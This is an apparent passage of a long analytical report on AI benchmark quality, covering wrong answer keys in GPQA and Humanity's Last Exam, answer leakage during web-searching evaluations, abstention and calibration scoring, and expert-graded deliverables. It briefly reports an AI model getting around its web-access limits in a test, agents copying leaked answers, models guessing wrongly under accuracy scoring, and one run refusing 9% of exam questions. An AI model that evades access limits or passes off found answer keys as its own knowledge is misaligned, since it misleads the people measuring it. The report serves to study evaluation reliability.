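Mistakes that an audit misses can also spread to later question sets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam research to flag suspicious questions, which people then inspect. Errors in the school mathematics set GSM8K and in MMLU-Pro had reappeared in later sets, sometimes in many variants, because the makers assumed the old keys were correct. Other flagged questions had no single best answer, for instance because two options were the same or the answer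 depended on a convention. HLE Bio/Chem Gold and HLE-Diamond both reuse questions from HLE, so they could have inherited errors from it.

### Mistakes in GPQA

Rein has said publicly that GPQA contains faulty questions. Specialists scored 65% on the full collection, so up to 35% of the questions could be faulty. Rein's team read all the specialists' comments and found that in 25% of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the answer key, the specialist had admitted or described their own mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%. The remaining 26% is an upper estimate of the share of faulty questions, because some specialists were probably wrong without realising it.

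The widely used Diamond subset should be much better. It includes a question only if both specialists got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Specialists can still agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, so Rein estimated that 74% to 100% of the questions are sound, and guessed that the share was near the top of that range. The top model's score of 96.3% supports this guess, since a model would struggle to match the key that often if a quarter of the answers were wrong, unless it had seen the key or could predict the key's mistakes.

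Solvers can still work out the expected answer to some faulty questions, so counting every flawed question as unanswerable would exaggerate the effect of the errors. The writer of one GPQA physics question attributed Kraus operators to a quantum state, when they belong to a process that changes the state, and got one of the formulas wrong. One specialist admitted to a careless mistake on the question but accepted the writer's answer, noting that a solver could have found it by eliminating options that broke certain mathematical conditions. Another physicist later told Rein that solvers could still identify the expected option.

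### The score ceiling

Wrong answers in the key limit what a model can score through knowledge alone. If a share *w* of the answers are wrong and a model is right on a share *a* of the sound questions, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *w*) + *mw*

where *m* is how often the model's answer matches a wrong key. Suppose that all of HLE's 15.4% disagreement consists of wrong keys and that the model never matches one. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions then scores 0.90 × 0.846, or about 76%. A perfect model would score 84.6%, which is the score ceiling. If FutureHouse's 29% is right for biology and chemistry, the ceiling in those subjects is only 71%.

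The formula can also be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the sound questions from its reported score. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% on HLE would correspond to an accuracy of about 66% on those questions.

These ceilings are approximate, because reviewers are sometimes wrong and models sometimes match a faulty key. In HLE-Verified, models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the questions that the auditors later changed. Some of those questions had faulty wording but a correct answer, so the match rate on questions with a wrong answer in the key was probably lower.

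Rein argues that a question set with many errors can still be useful as long as models score below its ceiling. Above the ceiling, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. The ceiling estimate may be too low because reviewers rejected some correct answers, or the model may have memorised the public answer key or learned to make the same mistakes as the question writers. Rein considers predicting other people's mistakes a useful skill in its own right, but it is different from knowing the subject. For example, an AI search tool that says an opened ampoule can be used for an hour earns a point on HLE, but if FutureHouse is right, that answer would be bad advice for a pharmacist.

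Testers could distinguish these cases by looking at a model's answers to questions whose keys auditors have corrected. A model that often gives the old, wrong answer has probably memorised the key or shares the question writers' misconceptions. HLE's makers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can switch to it when models reach the ceiling on the original and its scores stop being informative.

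## Tests in which models can search the web and run code

A pharmacist who isn't sure how long an opened ampoule stays usable can look it up, and so can an AI model with a search tool. The questions in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are meant to have search resistance, which means that nobody can find their answers quickly on the web. Otherwise, a right answer may show only that the test-taker had access to the right page, and a student with a phone might score as well as a specialist.

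Developers now report HLE scores both with and without search and other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists HLE under "Agentic search", next to a test of writing research reports.

### How the makers tested for search resistance

GPQA gave its questions to skilled non-experts, who scored only 34% even with full use of the web. HLE used models instead, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page. It ran its questions through GPT-4o search, GPT-4o mini search and Perplexity Sonar, all search models from 2024 and 2025, and flagged any question that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find. HLE replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool, and models scored about the same on the final set of April 2025 as on the previous version.

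A determined person can reword a query, read a long paper and notice that it answers the question in different words. Models can check thousands of questions faster and more cheaply, but HLE's procedure flagged a question only if a model got it right. If the model found the right page but misunderstood it, the question stayed in the dataset. GPT-4o could easily have done this with a difficult page because, unlike newer models, it did not reason at length before answering.

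Passing this check is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent that averaged 14 turns on each of 149 medical questions from HLE, searching, opening pages and deciding what to try next. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A person in a hurry may fail to piece together an answer from four obscure papers, while an agent that can take this many steps may succeed.

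GPQA's result is also dated. Its non-experts had access to the web as it was in 2023, whereas a non-expert today could ask a model that answers 96% of GPQA Diamond correctly.

### Scores with and without tools

The HLE scores below all come from the laboratories' own documents. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Vellum, an AI software company, repeats Anthropic's figures for the other three models. The last column divides the gain from tools by the share of questions that the model missed without them.

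| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

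Tools helped every model, but stronger models generally gained less. They missed fewer questions without tools, so they had less room to improve. Fable 5.1 also corrected a smaller share of its misses than the other models did.

Some of this may come from the test conditions. According to a web summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview tests, the model could use up to three million tokens with tools, three times Fable 5.1's limit. Safeguards can also lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside run in which Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53%.

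Wrong answer keys also limit how much tools can raise a score. If HLE's score ceiling is 84.6%, as its makers' audit suggests, then Fable 5.1 scored about 24 points below it without tools, and tools closed about 17% of that gap.

These figures don't separate the effect of search from the effect of code. Anthropic, for example, turned on web search, page fetching and code execution together. Its other tests give some idea of what code alone can do. On Chartography, which asks about 100 specialised charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% unaided and 86.2% with a tool for cropping the image and a workspace for running code. About 14% of HLE's questions include an image, though code may help less with identifying something in a picture than with reading a value off a chart.

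Tools added far less on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rose from 91.3% to 93.9%. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so the same rise on those questions would add about one point to the total score, or a quarter of Fable 5.1's gain. This is a rough guess, and code could well help more on HLE's mathematics, because the model had little room to improve on ArXivMath.

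To measure how much each tool raises the score, a developer would have to run the exam four times: with no tools, with code only, with search only, and with both. The gains from each tool alone might not add up to the gain from both, because a model that has to download a table and then analyse it needs both tools.

A small gain from tools also does not prove that the questions are hard to answer by searching. A model trained on the relevant page can answer without searching, so search adds nothing even if anyone could find the page in a minute. Models that learned less of the material in training can gain more. The agent that Wang and colleagues studied scored 15.4% on 149 HLE questions with search off and 24.8% with it on.

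### Questions and answers that leak onto the web

Most HLE questions were published with their answers so that other researchers could use them. Copies and discussions then spread to data-hosting sites, papers and forums. A model that searches for a phrase from a question may find a page with both the question and its answer, and can then answer correctly without using any knowledge of chemistry or medicine.

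Han and colleagues, who described the problem in 2025, looked for visits to Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. But a dataset's page may show neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore had another model check whether the pages an agent retrieved gave direct evidence of the answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose every step outsiders can inspect, on six medical question sets.

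| Question set | Questions on which the agent met the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical questions | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaks mattered most on MedMCQA, whose exam questions have been on the web for years. When the agent came across the answer online, it was right about 95% of the time. If it would otherwise have scored its usual 72% on those questions, leaks account for about 5 points of its 15-point gain.

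Leaked answers explain little of the gain from search on the harder question sets. The agent's score on MedXpertQA rose by 12 points, although it found the answer online for fewer than 1% of the questions. On HLE, it found three answers online, while search raised its number of correct answers from 23 to 37. Even if it got those three right only because of the leaks, search still added 11 correct answers. Blocking the pages with leaked answers would have reduced the score from 24.8% to no lower than 22.8%. The true number of leaks is probably a little higher, since the detector found only 83% of the leaks that people identified in Medbullets.

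Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. They compared the agent's score on HLE questions whose search results included a site known to host test material with its score on HLE questions whose results did not. Each group had fewer than 80 questions, and one group may have been easier. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the questions whose search results included such sites. A better experiment would run the same agent on the same questions twice, with the leaking pages blocked the second time.

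The study is more convincing about what agents do after finding a leaked answer. On MedQA, the agent's current guess was right 8% of the time just before it found one and 90% of the time one turn later. In one case, it found the question on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning to adopt the answer there.

Finding an answer online doesn't always raise the score much, however. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could evidently answer nearly all the questions without looking them up.

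Anthropic tries to keep leaked answers out of its HLE runs. Its blocklist has more than 70 entries, including Hugging Face, several homework sites, web archives and the *Nature* paper on HLE itself. A second model reads the record of every attempt and flags answers that seem to come from a page about HLE, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. After a model got around the limits on its web access in an internal test, Anthropic also tightened the rules on which pages a model may open.

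These checks don't catch every case the first time. In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools, though only from 53.1% to 53.0%, because a better detector had found three more cases. Scores measured with some sites blocked may also slightly understate what a model can do with the open web, since a historian or an engineer might have good reasons to use a web archive or Hugging Face.

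### Tests written for browsing models

Other tests are meant to measure search itself. Each question in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives several clues to something obscure. A question in this style might ask for a novel written by a former nurse and published by a now-closed small press in the year the author's home town flooded. Thousands of books fit any one clue, so finding the right one could take hours. Someone who has the title can check it against the clues in minutes, and a program can mark the answer because it is a short phrase.

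BrowseComp measures whether a model can choose good queries, abandon unproductive searches and keep going. Patent examiners and investigative journalists need these skills, but they also need to judge whether a source is reliable and decide what to do when two sources conflict. Those judgments matter much less in BrowseComp, where the clues are consistent and only one answer fits them all. R&D World reports scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 88.0% for Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for Mythos 5 as a team of agents.

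Even in these tests, knowledge and search are hard to separate. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question with all tools removed and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. One Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5%. Allowing four attempts raises the score, and the model's single-attempt score could be as low as 14%, but a model with no browser should score close to zero on a test of browsing.

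The researchers then gave models a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer. The models could still search, but their average score fell from 26.1% with no tools to 6.2%, and MiniMax's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. More than half of the models' queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in retrieved documents. When they retrieved useful evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

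*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models often guess from memory and use search to confirm the guess. Ignoring good evidence is clearly a weakness, but starting from a guess is not. A doctor who suspects a rare disease searches for that disease, and GPQA's non-experts probably did badly partly because they didn't know what to look for. Giving up a guess after finding no support for it is also usually reasonable, but not when someone has removed all the supporting documents from the collection being searched.

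Still, professionals constantly deal with facts that no model could have learned in training, such as last week's court ruling. *LiveBrowseComp* tests whether models can find such facts. Its 335 questions depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built, drawn from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and reports of software flaws. It leaves out famous events and any question that at least one of three people solved within 30 minutes. Every model scored below 2% without tools. When given tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp and ranked in a different order, although people needed about as much effort on either set. BrowseComp scores therefore overstate how well these models find things they don't already know.

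In DRACO, a test from the AI search company Perplexity, models write reports rather than single short answers. The 100 research tasks are based on what users have asked, and another model grades the reports against experts' criteria for accuracy, depth, presentation and sources. A report is closer to what a client would ask for, but the choice of grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, according to Anthropic.

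### Private questions and offline sandboxes

The simplest way to stop a model from finding the answers is to withhold them. In October 2026, tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index, a majority for the first time. HLE-Diamond is not private. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools, but models could still have seen many of the questions in training.

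HLE also has a private set, which its makers describe as equal in quality and difficulty to the public one. It helps only if someone tests models on it and publishes the results. As of August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard did not report any scores on it.

Outsiders cannot audit private questions. FutureHouse could challenge HLE's oganesson and ampoule answers because they were public. Artificial Analysis partly solves this problem for its own knowledge test, which has 3,000 private questions, by publishing a sample on which models perform about as well as they do on the rest.

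Even private questions usually have to pass through the computers of the company whose model is being tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

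A test can also let models run code without letting them search the web. On the hard subset of CritPt v2, the set of research-level physics problems, models write and run Python code in a sandbox with no internet connection. They can calculate but not look anything up, which suits problems whose difficulty lies in the derivation.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing search by giving every model the same sealed collection of documents. This makes results repeatable and lets testers remove leaked answers, but they need to prepare the collection carefully because even curated sources can contain answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

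Another remedy is to use new questions, though they don't stay new for long. ArXivMath draws problems every month from recent mathematics papers. Anthropic used the June 2026 set, but Mythos 5.1's training data also runs to June 2026, so the company could not rule out that the data included some of the papers.

### Whether a test with tools is closer to professional work

Professionals routinely look things up, as when a pharmacist checks a standard, and this doesn't make them incompetent. A hospital or law firm that buys an AI system will normally let it search, so its score with tools is a better measure of the product in use than its score without them. Closed-book scores also penalise models for not memorising details that a specialist would look up. On the open-book assessment of American hospitalists, doctors' scores were still associated with their patients' death rates, which suggests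 that a test can allow reference material without becoming less informative.

HLE's makers removed questions that a quick search could answer, so adding search to the exam measures research skill on questions chosen to make that skill less useful. Tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points on BrowseComp but only 5.8 on HLE, with four attempts at each question in both cases. A firm that used the HLE gain to estimate what search adds would probably expect too little, because a good reference source directly answers many of the questions that come up in ordinary work.

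A score with tools also does not show whether the model knew the answer or found it. The difference matters when the web has no relevant page, as with a confidential merger or an unpublished experiment, and when the page is wrong, as with the presentation that FutureHouse blamed for HLE's ampoule answer. Otherwise, it may not matter to a buyer who needs correct answers.

A test of how well models look things up for work could start with questions that specialists had to look up in the past month. Many of these would take ten minutes to answer with a good reference book, and HLE's search check would have excluded them.

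## Measurements of abstention, consistency and asking for missing information

Abstention means declining to answer because one does not know enough. A pharmacist who can't establish how long an opened ampoule stays usable, for example, should say so and throw the ampoule away. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a model that admits it doesn't know scores zero, the same as a model that invents a wrong answer. Guessing is not penalized and is sometimes right, so of two equally knowledgeable models, the one that always guesses will tend to score higher. The exam therefore gives developers no reason to value abstention.

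### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten influential tests and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

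*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 0.9 makes it cost 9. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy. Some human exams have long used such penalties, among them India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

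Suppose that on 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 55 |
| A wrong answer costs 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 20 | 50 |
| A wrong answer costs 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −60 | 40 |

The two models may know the same things. If B had guessed on its 40 blanks and got 5 right, it would have matched A's results. Those guesses succeed one time in eight, so B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a seventh of the credit for a right one. In most professions, the harm from a wrong answer is proportionally far greater, as when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist.

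*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. When the researchers added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower at first because it abstained more, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly. A lead of a few points on a test scored by accuracy may therefore show only that one model guesses more.

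The same paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. When told that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

To reduce errors, the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the instructions stated the scoring, the method improved the results at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

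The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy can discourage developers from making a useful change, but not how often developers reject a change for that reason. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they did the research, so they may know more about this than they could demonstrate. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and scored below o4-mini on accuracy, so developers can evidently resist this incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also accepts that tests don't directly cause false answers.

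Another cause of false answers is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after this stage, the share of arbitrary facts such as birthdays that a model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain instead. HLE's filter favoured facts that appear in only one or two specialist papers, which are the facts a model should be least certain about.

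### Calibration error on HLE

Humanity's Last Exam measured how closely models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, asking for a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the answers to which it gives 50%. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Squaring the gaps before averaging them makes large gaps count for more.

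The first four rows below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The rest come from Scale AI's February 2026 figures for the exam.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
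| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% |

Some of the fall in calibration error from 89% to 50% follows automatically from higher accuracy rather than from better self-knowledge. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 85 points when it gets 5% of questions right and 60 points when it gets 30% right, even though it is no better at judging its own answers. Adding accuracy to calibration error gives the highest average confidence a model could have stated. This limit is about 75% for GPT-5, so its average confidence must have been noticeably below 90%. The limit is 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it could be much more accurate than GPT-5 and still state high confidence in almost every answer.

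Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. On the August 2025 leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, two models had calibration errors of only 34% and 39%, although their accuracy of about 20% was below GPT-5's. By February 2026, three of the strongest models still had calibration errors between 46% and 50%.

HLE's model filter also made the earliest models look worse calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If the makers keep only the 300 it got wrong, its confidence on those is still 70% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error rises from zero to 70 points. GPT-4o was used for filtering and GPT-5 was not, so comparing them is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. Wrong answer keys add to the error for every model. If 15.4% of HLE's keys are wrong, a model that answered every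 question correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15 points.

Kalai and colleagues also object to using calibration error as a measure of false answers. A model that is always wrong and assigns 0% confidence to each answer has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but assigns 0% confidence has the worst possible error. A busy reader might ignore the confidence figure and rely only on the answer.

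### Separating knowledge from false answers

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures false answers directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model sorts the replies into *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. Three scores follow:

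- Accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. The index uses Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with *t* = 0.5, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

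In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, despite a lower accuracy of 36%. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which is a weakness of the index. No model came close to doing this, and the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

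The hallucination rate is even easier to game. In one later set of results, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it answered very few questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the 3,000-question version with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, but its index implies that it answers another 22% of questions incorrectly and abstains or gives a partial answer on only 10%. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which, combined with its index, implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

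These two models compare in the same way as models A and B. Fable 5.1 ranks higher on accuracy alone because it gives roughly nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but it also gives 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That could be true when brainstorming for a pub quiz, or when a user checks every answer anyway. Carbon would be much safer for unsupervised advice on drug doses.

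Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and avoiding false answers separately in its overall index, with weights of 10% and 5%. This helps readers see which ability a model has, but a model that never answered would still receive the full 5%.

### Requests with something missing

AA-Omniscience is as strict as HLE in ruling out questions that need interpretation. Its question-writing program first produced the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases fit that description, so the program narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped another question, about the output of a copper mine at a given copper price, because it could not make the wording clear enough.

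A client could easily ask the first version, and a good lawyer would ask which country's law applied and what the client wanted the case for. Likewise, if someone asks how long a medicine keeps once opened, a pharmacist may first need to know whether it comes in a vial or an ampoule. HLE's question specifies an ampoule, so a model doesn't need to ask.

Ordinary scoring also gives models no credit for asking for missing information. Plain accuracy scoring counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience counts it as an abstention, so a model that asks exactly the right question gets the same score as one that declines to answer.

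Researchers can test whether a model notices missing or false information by taking an answerable question and removing a necessary fact or adding a false one. They then count how often the model asks about the problem, declines to answer, or answers anyway. They also need to test the model on the original question, because otherwise a model that questioned everything would get full marks.

Kalai and colleagues ran a very small trial along these lines in November 2025. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, without giving any context. Each model gave a different wrong expansion, one of them an investment fund, and none asked where the letters came from. In an earlier trial, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The explicit instruction makes this second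 failure worse. However, one acronym and one birthday are too few to show how often models do this, and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

False premises are also a known weak point. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected widely shared examples of elementary mistakes by leading models, and false-premise questions were one of the five areas covered. Professionals often meet such questions, as when a tenant asks how to word an appeal but the deadline passed last week. A model that drafts an excellent letter without mentioning the deadline has failed the tenant, even though it answered the question. The collected examples show that models make this kind of mistake, but they provide little evidence of how often, because people on social media share the funniest mistakes.

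Some closed questions have "can't tell" as the right answer. One established test of social bias describes two people of different religions running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The scene doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Such questions can be marked as objectively as any other, but the test-taker can see "unknown" among the options, and clients don't supply that option.

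Scoring whether a question was worth asking is harder. An assistant has to ask enough to avoid dangerous mistakes without tiring the client with questions about every detail, and the right balance depends on how serious a mistake would be and how busy the client is. A tester could withhold a fact, supply it if the model asks, deduct a few marks for each question and mark the final answer against a key. Some clinical studies already do roughly this by having models question simulated patients and order tests. Setting the penalty still requires a judgement about what clients want, but the marking needs no further judgement once the tester has fixed and announced it.

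No single confidence threshold for abstaining suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions and testing models at several different thresholds. They acknowledge the main drawback, which is that real users almost never state one, whereas a good adviser infers from the situation how careful to be. The paper's three categories of response (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") also leave no room for a reply such as "probably radon, but check", which is often the most useful thing an expert can say.

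### Consistency on easy questions

Clients also expect a professional to give the same correct answer from one day to the next. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026, tests this with 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

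Of the 18 models tested, the top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and with four attempts at each prompt they solved every family at least once. When every attempt at every prompt in a family had to be right, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for solving a family at least once and the score for solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

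Under the strict score, a model passes a family of four prompts, each attempted four times, only if all 16 answers are right. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only about 61% of the families. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. This helps users somewhat, because they can learn which kinds of task to check. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

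The 85.8% figure also makes models look less reliable on easy tasks than they generally are, because the test was filtered, as HLE was. A seed prompt qualified only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to a human. A person who counted mugs 16 times would probably make occasional mistakes too.

The results still matter for long tasks. A model that gets each routine step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. Comparing two answers, as in the experiment on GPT-5, can reveal errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors the model repeats, such as misreading the same picture the same way every time.

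### Whether training has improved these skills

Models have become better overall at avoiding false answers. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, the highest index score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Artificial Analysis' results earlier in 2026, and then to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, in the last results before the October revision.

Much of this came from models knowing more. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the earlier 2026 results, 57%, and an index of 20, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 86%, no better than GPT-5's 81%. Its index was 30 points higher than GPT-5's because it knew more of the answers. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of all the questions falsely, and Fable 5.1 about 24% on the same version, so a user would see fewer false answers from Fable 5.1. But as a share of the questions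 each model failed to get right, false answers rose from roughly half to nearly three-quarters. This second comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, because the questions it still missed were presumably harder and more misleading.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have made real progress in abstaining instead of guessing. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, so it answered no more than about 65% of questions correctly. Given its index of 44, its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% shows that a model can be both knowledgeable and cautious.

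Developers' own figures also suggest improvement, but they can be less reliable than they appear. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. On launch day, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, but a reported rate that can halve in a day is a poor basis for deciding how much checking a model's work needs.

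## Comparisons with professional work graded by experts

Clients pay professionals for deliverables, which are finished pieces of work such as a contract, a set of drawings or a sales forecast. Since 2025, several organisations have asked models to produce deliverables and graded the results. The grades give researchers a criterion for models, much as patients' death rates did for doctors.

A deliverable has no answer key, so someone has to judge it. In a blind comparison, a specialist sees a model's work and a professional's work without labels and says which is better. Other graders check the work against a rubric of specific requirements or ask whether a reasonable client would accept it.

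Rubrics are the easiest to apply consistently, but they don't cover anything their writers failed to anticipate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried rubrics first and found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A blind comparison can catch such faults, but a model's work can lose even when a client would happily have used it.

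### GDPval

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows a task in which a sound technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request specifies who sings, who wears earpieces and which instruments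 need their own connection box.

For the published results, experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable. Each comparison took over an hour. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. They would have agreed 50% of the time if they had picked a winner at random each time.

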